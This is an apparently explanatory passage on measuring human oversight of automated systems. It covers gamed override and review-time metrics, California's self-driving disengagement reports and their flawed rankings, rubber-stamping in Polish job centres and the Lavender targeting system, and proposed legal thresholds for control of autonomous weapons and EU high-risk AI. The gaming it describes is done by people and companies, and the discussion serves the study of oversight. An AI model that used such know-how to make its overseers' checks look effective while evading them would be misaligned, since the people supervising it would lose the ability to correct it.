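Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 of them wrong. An override reverses a decision, so it corrects an error if the decision was wrong and creates one otherwise.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides exactly the 80 errors | 8% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 80 cases at random | 8% | about 6 | about 74 | about 147 |
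| Overrides only 20 obvious errors | 2% | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The random reviewer overrides the system as often as the perfect one but leaves more wrong decisions than a reviewer who approves everything. A manager who treats 8% as the ideal override rate because the system errs 8% of the time would praise the random reviewer and reprimand the one who corrected 20 errors without overturning any correct decisions.

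If the system's error rate is known, a low override rate limits how many errors the reviewer can have caught. If the reviewer overrides a share $r$ of outputs and a share $e$ is wrong, the hit rate, or share of errors caught, can't be higher than $r/e$. With 80 errors in 1,000 outputs and 10 overrides, the reviewer caught at most 12.5% of the errors. But if the system made only 10 errors, the same 10 overrides could have caught all of them. High override rates are much less informative. With 80 errors, the reviewer would have to override more than 920 of the 1,000 outputs to be certain of catching even one.

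The error rate has to come from an independent check of the outputs. Estimating it from the overrides is circular, because a reviewer who never objects will make the system look flawless.

### Other ways to raise a score

| What people do | Score that improves | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave files open on the screen | Review time | Errors found in approved cases |
| Plant easy faults, or announce the test | Catch rate | Misses among the system's own errors |
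| Set a quota for disagreement | Override rate | Share of overrides that were correct |
| Test on quiet days | Time to intervene | Waiting times at the busiest hours |
| Count fewer things as decisions | Almost any rate | A complete log of what the system did |

Review time is a reasonable clue to how carefully someone reviewed the work, as long as nobody is trying to influence it. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment spent almost twice as long on the defects they fixed as on those they missed. But once managers set a minimum time, a reviewer can meet it by leaving a file open without reading it.

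The choice of planted faults can affect the catch rate more than the reviewer does. Participants in that experiment caught the easiest silent defect 75% of the time and the hardest 8% of the time. A test with nine of the easy faults for every hard one would give a catch rate of about 68%, and the opposite mix would give about 15%.

A quota for disagreement can force even a perfect reviewer to introduce errors. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewer must override 5%, they have to override 40 correct outputs to meet the quota. Tests can also end up on quiet days without any dishonesty, because that is when staff have time for a drill.

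Narrowing the definition of a decision is the hardest way of gaming the figures to notice, because failures outside the definition are left out of the record. A benefits office could count only stopped payments as decisions, leaving out delays and reductions. Something similar happened in California with companies' reports, made for more than a decade, of how often humans took over from self-driving cars.

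### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and "disengagements" every year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Claims Journal (2020) described the figures as the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public.

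The definition left companies a lot of room for interpretation. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), which argues for sharing such data with the public, points out that California did not define "immediate" or "safe operation". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that some manufacturers left out takeovers they considered unnecessary.

Apple's reports show how much the definition of a disengagement could matter. MacRumors' *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank* (2019) appeared one day before the full reports explained how Apple had counted disengagements. MacRumors' follow-up, *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019), reported that Apple had changed its counting method halfway through the year.

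| Period | What Apple counted | Miles | Disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | All takeovers and software disengagements | 24,604 | 76,557 |
| From July 2018 | Only those that might have led to a safety incident or a traffic violation | 56,135 | 28 |

The disengagement rate went from about three per mile to one every 2,005 miles. The cars may have improved, but hardly by a factor of 6,000. Claims Journal reports about 118 miles per disengagement for 2019, which is up from one mile the year before but would be a steep decline from 2,005.

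Cruise's autonomous vehicles went from 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second. According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, Cruise attributed the increase to upgrades and revamped testing procedures. Readers can't tell from the published rate how much each contributed.

### Why the rankings misled

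TechNode's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy* (2020) reported that the Chinese company Baidu topped the 2019 ranking with six disengagements in 108,300 miles. Waymo came second, with 110 in 1.45 million miles, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. The South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google’s Waymo in California’s self-driving report?* noted that some Chinese media were quick to celebrate. Yet three more disengagements would have dropped Baidu to third place, behind Waymo and Cruise.

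The uncertainty is easy to calculate if we assume that disengagements occur independently and at a steady rate.

| | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 6 | 18,050 | 8,300 to 49,200 |
| Waymo | 110 | 13,219 | 11,000 to 16,000 |

A company with exactly Waymo's rate would have had six or fewer disengagements in Baidu's mileage about 29% of the time.

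Differences in where and how companies tested were probably a bigger problem than chance. In California, Cruise tested only in San Francisco, while Waymo also drove in suburbs and on freeways. Baidu's average distance between disengagements rose 88-fold in a year, from 205 miles, which makes it doubtful that the two figures measured the same thing.

Some people in the industry thought the rankings also changed behaviour. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, said companies were testing in easier places to reduce their disengagement counts, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that test drivers might feel pressured and hesitate to switch on autonomous mode. In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, the law professor Bryant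 Walker Smith said a company could look good by registering in California and never testing there. Tesla came close to this in 2019, when it reported one 12-mile journey and no disengagements.

These critics often had a stake in the metric. Waymo (2019) presented its falling rate as a sign that its cars were getting better. A year later, after Baidu had overtaken it, Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities. The second statement may well be right, but Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, understandably found some of the companies' objections "disingenuous".

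The DMV repeatedly warned against comparing companies. Its final announcement of the figures, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), said the reports were not designed for this. They left out simulations, private roads, testing in other states and cars operating under deployment permits. Such warnings had little effect. The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California* cautioned that drivers' subjective decisions weakened comparisons between companies, but still called Baidu the "leader".

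*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the reports as an example of a wider error, in which people rank systems using data collected for monitoring. Dividing by mileage does not make the data comparable if the roads, definitions and recording methods differ.

The disengagement rate is also flawed as a measure of human control because it improves when the driver misses a mistake. Suppose two identical cars each drive 100,000 miles and make 20 mistakes that call for a takeover. One driver catches all 20 and the other catches 10, and by luck none of the missed mistakes causes a crash. The attentive driver's car scores 5,000 miles per disengagement, and the inattentive driver's car scores 10,000.

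Not every takeover corrects an error. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* identifies 35 kinds of reasons that users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems gave for disengagements. Only seven concern situations the automation couldn't handle, while others involve the driver's state or their perception of other people.

### What California counts now

California ended the disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what companies must report instead, along with their mileage and crashes:

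- system failures that make a test driver take over;
- "immobilizations", in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a human has to drive or retrieve it;
- hard braking during tests, if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

Hard braking has a physical threshold, so companies have less room to decide what counts. A developer could still tune its cars to brake just below the threshold, which might be safer or more dangerous depending on the situation. The immobilization reports are the most relevant to human control, because they record how many minutes the car stood still before somebody drove it away. Before these reports, the DMV had learned of such incidents only from social media and the news.

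Reports of system failures still depend on judgement. The California DMV argues in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It says the old rule covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, although the regulation itself mentioned only failures and takeovers needed for safety. The new system-failure category, which stakeholders had asked for, covers takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. If a car with no apparent fault misjudges a cyclist and the driver steps in, a company might conclude that it has nothing to report, even though the takeover would be good evidence of human control.

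Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* defended the old reports as the only way for the public to find out what companies were doing on public roads. But the group also read them as proof that the cars weren't ready to drive alone, which the figures couldn't establish.

### Rubber-stamping and the moral crumple zone

A low override rate in a public office often raises suspicion of rubber-stamping, or routine approval without checking. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, reported in 2019 that they had questioned fewer than 1 in 100. The low rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, since nobody knew how many profiles were wrong. AlgorithmWatch's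 explanations for it, which included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors, are stronger evidence.

Anonymous sources told +972 Magazine that analysts spent 20 seconds on each recommendation from Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting system, but that figure doesn't establish what the analysts did. Two other claims from these sources are more damaging, if true. They said that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that analysts often checked only whether the target was a man, which could not reveal that the system had picked the wrong man. To test these claims, which the military denies, investigators would need to know how many recommendations analysts rejected and have someone independent re-examine a sample of those they approved.

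When a nominal check fails, the person who performed it often gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

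One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a control room light suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Many accounts blamed the operators' mistakes, although the control room had given them misleading information.

A good control score could make this worse. Suppose a company tests the reviewer from the earlier queueing example on a quiet day, with 5 agents, and reports that the reviewer decides 96% of requests within ten minutes. Months later, with 14 agents running, an urgent request waits for half an hour and a patient comes to harm. A reviewer working at the usual speed had only a 28% chance of deciding in time under that night's conditions, but the 96% figure makes this reviewer look negligent. The company would have used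 the score to reassure its regulator, and could now use it to blame the reviewer.

An overall average can hide an operator's lack of authority. Investigators should therefore reconstruct the time, information and powers the operator had during the incident, and treat earlier scores as background.

### Countermeasures and their costs

The easiest protection is to publish measures in pairs, so that gaming one worsens the other. Checking the 80 overrides in the first example would distinguish the perfect reviewer, who was right every time, from the random one, who was right 8% of the time. But a reviewer who overrides only the most obvious errors would also be right every time, so somebody has to check a sample of approved cases as well. If 300 randomly chosen approvals contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate among approvals is below 1%. At ten minutes per case, checking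 them takes 50 hours.

Hidden tests are harder to prepare for. Employees can know that tests take place without knowing when. The tests still take up working time, and employees may resent them. A reviewer who expects tests may also mistake a real emergency for a drill. To guard against planting faults that are too easy to spot, testers can use Ghanem's comparison of how often a reviewer misses the system's own errors and how often they miss planted ones.

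Outside auditors have less reason to flatter the organisation, but they depend on it for data. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, because the company that runs a system usually has the fullest records and an interest in the result. They recommend controlled access to data and independent replication, both of which cost money and may expose trade secrets.

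An auditor can also be formally independent and still miss the same errors as the organisation it audits. Ghanem warns that two organisations with separate staff and finances may share blind spots because they use the same AI model.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| System makes an error | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Auditor misses an error that is there | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Error gets past both | 0.2% | 12.6% | 6.4% |

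Errors get past both the system and the auditor in 6.4% of cases, rather than the 4% you would get by multiplying the two averages, because the two tend to fail on the same cases. Checking with a different kind of tool, or with people who haven't seen the AI's answer, can reduce the overlap but usually costs more.

Raw logs let outsiders recalculate a figure under another definition. With Apple's full logs, for example, anyone could have applied both counting methods to both periods. Logs also contain failures that a rate doesn't show. Waymo had the lowest disengagement rate for 2017. But when the DMV asked eight companies for more detail, Waymo acknowledged that one of its cars had not detected a sign forbidding a right turn on red, according to The Drive's *California Reports Highlight Autonomous Cars' Shortcomings*. A partial record can mislead as badly as a rate. The State Assembly says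 Cruise lost its driverless permit in 2023 after claims that it had paused a crash video before the part where its car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

Complete logs can reveal private information about operators and the public, and they take time to read. Collecting them can also discourage the behaviour they record. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) reports that Nvidia's test drivers had to complete a survey after every disengagement before the car would drive itself again. The survey produces better explanations, but it also gives a busy driver a reason not to take over. Automatic recording with a short voice note might avoid most of the burden.

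A confidence interval takes little work to calculate, and publishing one would have shown that Baidu's lead over Waymo could easily be chance. However, a company with a poor score can point to a wide interval and say that nobody has shown it to be worse than its rivals. More testing can narrow the interval, but it can't correct for easier roads or a convenient definition. Organisations should therefore publish the definition and test conditions in the same table as the score, where a journalist compiling a ranking is more likely to see them than in a separate disclaimer.

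## Degree or threshold: using a graded measure in rules

Even with a carefully reported score, a regulator must still decide, yes or no, whether a system may run under a particular person's supervision. A law could set a minimum score, or it could return to the labels and simply require a human in the loop. Some scholars argue that the labels mark a real difference that scales of automation hide.

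### A gate and a switch

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that being in the loop and being on the loop differ in kind. They call the role of a human in the loop "constitutive" and compare the human to a gate, because the process can't produce a decision without them. They call the role of a human on the loop "corrective" and compare the human to a switch, because the process runs by default and the human can only redirect it.

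Replacing approval with a veto moves a system from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation. Baum and Laux treat this single step as a break, because the human is no longer a necessary part of the process and instead corrects it from outside.

A person's role doesn't depend on how closely they watch. Suppose a supervisor watches an AI agent all day and never steps in. If the agent needed the supervisor's sign-off, the supervisor was in the loop, however routine the sign-off was. If it didn't, the supervisor was on the loop and made no causal difference to any decision that day, although they would have stopped a bad one.

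Baum and Laux also conclude that human oversight is always an on-the-loop role. They define an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor the system, and to intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce its risks. A person who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but does none of this. One person can hold both roles, but somebody who has to keep a process moving is poorly placed to judge it. Where one person must hold both, Baum and Laux suggest that a second, independent person review patterns across many decisions.

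### Degrees within each role

A rule about response times can't treat the gate and switch roles the same way, because the action waits if a human in the gate role hesitates but goes ahead if a human in the switch role does.

But people in the same role can differ in how effective they are. The two welfare reviewers described at the start were both gates, and only one had much control. Baum and Laux accept this. They write that on-the-loop arrangements differ in their capacity for effective intervention, and they describe their distinction as complementary to levels of automation. Their definition of an overseer also depends on a degree, since someone must decide how much risk reduction counts as "substantial".

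The role also doesn't show which person has more control. The testers in Anthropic's study had to approve commands before they ran, and they rejected 13.6% of the dangerous ones. A watcher with only a veto who stopped a third of the dangerous commands would have prevented more than twice as many. Baum and Laux would probably agree, because they think good on-the-loop supervision can protect people better than perfunctory approval.

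The boundary of the corrective role is also unclear. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a car asks the driver to confirm lane changes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The driver is in the loop for the first and on the loop for the second. For the third, they write that the driver is "not meaningfully" a real-time supervisor, though a driver who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand has another kind of corrective role, which they call "anticipatory". If a driver can use a ten-second veto but not a ten-millisecond one, the veto stops being usable somewhere in between. That point depends on the driver's intervention latency, so borderline cases require measurement even though the difference is one of kind.

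The car example also shows that a person's role depends on which decision we ask about. A developer who approves an agent's plan and then watches it run commands is in the loop for the plan and on the loop for the commands. A company could truthfully report either role, so a rule that refers to the loop has to specify which decision it means.

### Why a rule needs a cut-off

Control can vary continuously, but a regulator either grants a permit or refuses it, and a court either convicts or acquits. The same problem arises in drink-driving law. The risk of a crash rises gradually with blood alcohol, with no jump at 0.08%, the limit in most American states, or at 0.05%, the limit in much of Europe. Legislatures still set a limit because the police need something they can check at the roadside and drivers need to know the rule in advance.

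Aviation regulators use several thresholds. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that could cause a catastrophe must have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, while less serious failures may be more frequent. The regulators also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Rules can therefore combine a numerical limit with a flat prohibition.

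Both comparisons make a threshold for human control look easier to set and apply than it is. Decades of crash data connect blood alcohol with risk, but very little evidence connects any control score with harm. A breath test also takes only minutes, whereas measuring control takes longer. The aviation figure is a closer parallel, because nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers have to calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of its parts. The calculation goes wrong if failures that look independent are linked, as it does for the chain from noticing an error to stopping it.

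A cut-off also needs a rule about testing error. Suppose a law requires reviewers to catch at least 80% of errors, and testers plant 50 faults. The obvious pass mark is 40 out of 50, but a stricter one is 45, the lowest result that would show a true rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence.

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Chance of catching 40 or more | Chance of catching 45 or more |
|---|---|---|
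| 75% | 26% | 1% |
| 85% | 88% | 22% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 96% |

With the lower pass mark, about a quarter of the reviewers who catch 75% of errors would pass. With the higher pass mark, most of the reviewers who catch 85% would fail, although they meet the law's standard. A larger test would make both mistakes less likely. Until one is available, the law has to specify who bears the risk of a wrong result, and it seems fair to put more of that risk on the organisation when a missed error could kill somebody.

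### How high, and who decides

The cut-off should generally rise with the stakes. Suppose a share $p$ of a system's decisions are harmful failures, each costing $L$ on average, and a regulator will tolerate an average loss of $T$ per decision. The operator then has to stop at least this share of the failures:

$$s = 1 - \frac{T}{pL}$$

If 1% of decisions are harmful failures and the regulator tolerates a loss of $20 per decision, the requirement climbs steeply.

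| Average cost of a failure | Loss per decision without oversight | Share the operator must stop |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | None |
| $10,000 | $100 | 80% |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | 98% |

The operator in the earlier example, who stopped 57% of harmful actions, would fail in the second row. Because the cut-off rises with the stakes, few operators of any kind are likely to pass in the third row, so the regulator would have to ban the use or limit what the system can do.

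The formula needs a numerical value for harm, and few people would accept one for killing the wrong person. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose rules for weapons that don't need such a value. They reject a single level of control for all weapons, because the level required should depend on the weapon and how people use it. But they require humans to perform three functions in every case: helping to prevent unlawful attacks when the weapon goes wrong, being answerable for the result, and making the moral decisions that affect people's lives and property. The strictest levels of control apply by default because the behaviour of autonomous weapons is so uncertain. States may accept a looser level only for exceptions that they list in an international agreement.

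A system like C-RAM, which fires at incoming rockets too fast for anyone to approve each shot, is an obvious candidate for an exception. Under the default rule, a military that wants such an exception has to persuade other states rather than its own lawyers. This is attractive because those who have to meet a cut-off should not set it, but it also makes the scheme depend on an agreement that states have not reached. The levels also describe only authority. An operator with half a second to veto is at the same level as one with ten minutes, so each exception would also need a minimum time margin.

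Kwik's five elements would give a lawyer more to check. Kwik developed them for commanders. Each could become some kind of legal requirement, but only some are suited to numerical measurement.

| Element | What a rule could require |
|---|---|
| Awareness | The commander passes a test on how the weapon fails |
| Weaponeering | The weapon has approval for this type of target |
| Context control | A maximum area, duration and number of engagements |
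| Prediction | A minimum forecasting skill in the conditions of use |
| Accountability | A named commander who approved the attack |

Context control is the easiest element to quantify, since it can be measured in square kilometres and minutes, which investigators can look up in a log. A forecasting requirement would be harder to enforce, because failures in combat are too rare to test forecasts against. It might also be redundant if prediction results from the other elements, as Kwik holds.

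### What the legal texts ask for

None of the main texts sets a minimum score for human control. For autonomous weapons, the most important draft comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, which negotiates under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood on 18 December 2025, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, states should:

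- keep such weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- make sure that the people responsible can "adequately" anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- prevent the system from "significantly" modifying its mission without a human;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in a "timely" manner, or that it can disable itself.

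The list resembles Kwik's elements, especially context control, prediction and accountability. Most of the places where a limit could go have an adverb or adjective instead.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls it a diplomatic breakthrough that leaves key questions open. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from three days before the adoption, lists the components of human control in paragraph 36 of the draft report. They are much the same as in December, and none includes a figure. Human Rights Watch also wanted "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control", presumably to prevent states from claiming that a machine could exercise the control.

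The report uses a difference in kind to determine which weapons fall under these requirements. It characterises an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that is *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. A weapon with that capability therefore counts even when somebody supervises it. According to an automatic transcript by the United Nations, the chair explained that the designers' intentions make no difference. The chair also distinguished a group of targets that personnel have picked out, such as a particular formation, from a category of targets within which the system chooses. Amoroso and Tamburrini made much the same distinction with their example of a salvo of missiles and a column of tanks.

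In a network, though, it may be unclear what the weapon is. EJIL: Talk! describes sensors, analysis software and launchers that swap roles during an operation, so the makeup of the "system" changes and may be impossible to determine beforehand. This makes control hard to measure, because a measure has to specify what the human is controlling.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have described "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation.

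Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The article's only numerical requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This sets a minimum number of people but doesn't measure how much control they have, and a second person adds little if both trust the software.

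Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Article 22 seems to require a human in the loop, and someone who approves decisions without reviewing them might satisfy it. They think Article 14 can protect people better because it requires the overseer to be effective. The EU's highest court has already moved towards a question of degree under the older law. In the SCHUFA case, which Baum and Laux cite, it held that producing a credit score can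 itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Douer and Meyer's measure of the human's share is one way to estimate how strongly, although the court did not require a figure.

Technical standards could supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, covers how well people can observe a system's state, how control passes to them and what resources the transfer takes. It is a general framework, so whoever applies it must set the limits. A related project, ISO/IEC 42105, concerns guidance on human oversight. A standard for one type of product could be more specific, as aviation standards are. It might also have to cover the overseer's working conditions, which Faas and colleagues expect to become part of compliance testing.

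### The November 2026 conference

The Geneva draft went to a review conference of the weapons convention in November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, which extends the talks by two years. They did not commit to binding rules, and *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate them.

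Support for going further was broad. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states that considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, noted that 66 of them belonged to the convention. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries favour binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among those opposed.

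Campaigners were disappointed. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the experts' report a sufficient foundation for negotiations, even though it understated the progress made. After the conference, Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short.

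The ICRC (2026) had welcomed the experts' text in August as a fair record of where states agree, while arguing that it lacked several critical elements. Turkey, by contrast, accepted the text but put on record that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war, and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

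The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. This probably helps to explain the use of adjectives such as "context-appropriate", which all sides can accept and interpret differently. A state whose weapons would fail a numerical limit has a strong reason to block it.

### A licence or an empty promise

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would be wary of a numerical limit because it would permit any weapon that met it. The ICRC (2026) wants a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and wants other autonomous weapons used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Human Rights Watch also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. If the objection is that a machine should not select a human being to kill, it still applies even when an operator stops 95% of wrong attacks. A limit might even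 make such weapons respectable, since a government could present a test certificate instead of defending their use.

Negotiators might also set the minimum at whatever level existing weapons already achieve. People tend to treat a minimum as a target, and organisations could then manipulate their results to reach it.

The opposite worry is that a standard without any measurement would not constrain anyone. Turkey's reading shows how little a requirement for "judgement and control" might change in practice. Requiring analysts to exercise "appropriate" judgement would not settle the dispute over Lavender any more than the label "in the loop" does. A rule that set a minimum review time and required a check of the target's identity would at least give investigators specific facts to check.

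However, courts can make a vague standard clearer over time. They have applied "reasonable care" for generations, and their rulings gradually show people what it requires. Article 14 could develop in this way, because regulators and courts will apply it to particular systems. The wording of the Geneva draft is less likely to, because few courts ever examine a military's targeting decisions and much of the evidence is secret. The case for a number is therefore stronger for weapons than for hiring software, although a number for weapons would also be harder for outsiders to check.

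The fear that a minimum control score would license any weapon that meets it is a good reason not to let the score settle whether a weapon is lawful, but a weaker reason to have no minimum. A driver below the alcohol limit can still commit the offence of dangerous driving, and an aircraft that meets the probability target can still fail certification under the single-failure rule. The Geneva draft already has room for a similar arrangement because it lists its prohibitions separately from the measures for ensuring control. States could forbid autonomous attacks on people regardless of the operator's score and set numerical minimums for other uses.

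Those minimums should apply to separate components rather than to one overall figure, which could be high even if the operator has no power to stop anything. For a system that shoots down rockets, for example, the rule could require that in a set share of unannounced drills, the crew halt a simulated attack on a friendly aircraft in time. It would also have to give somebody outside the crew's chain of command the right to see the drill records.
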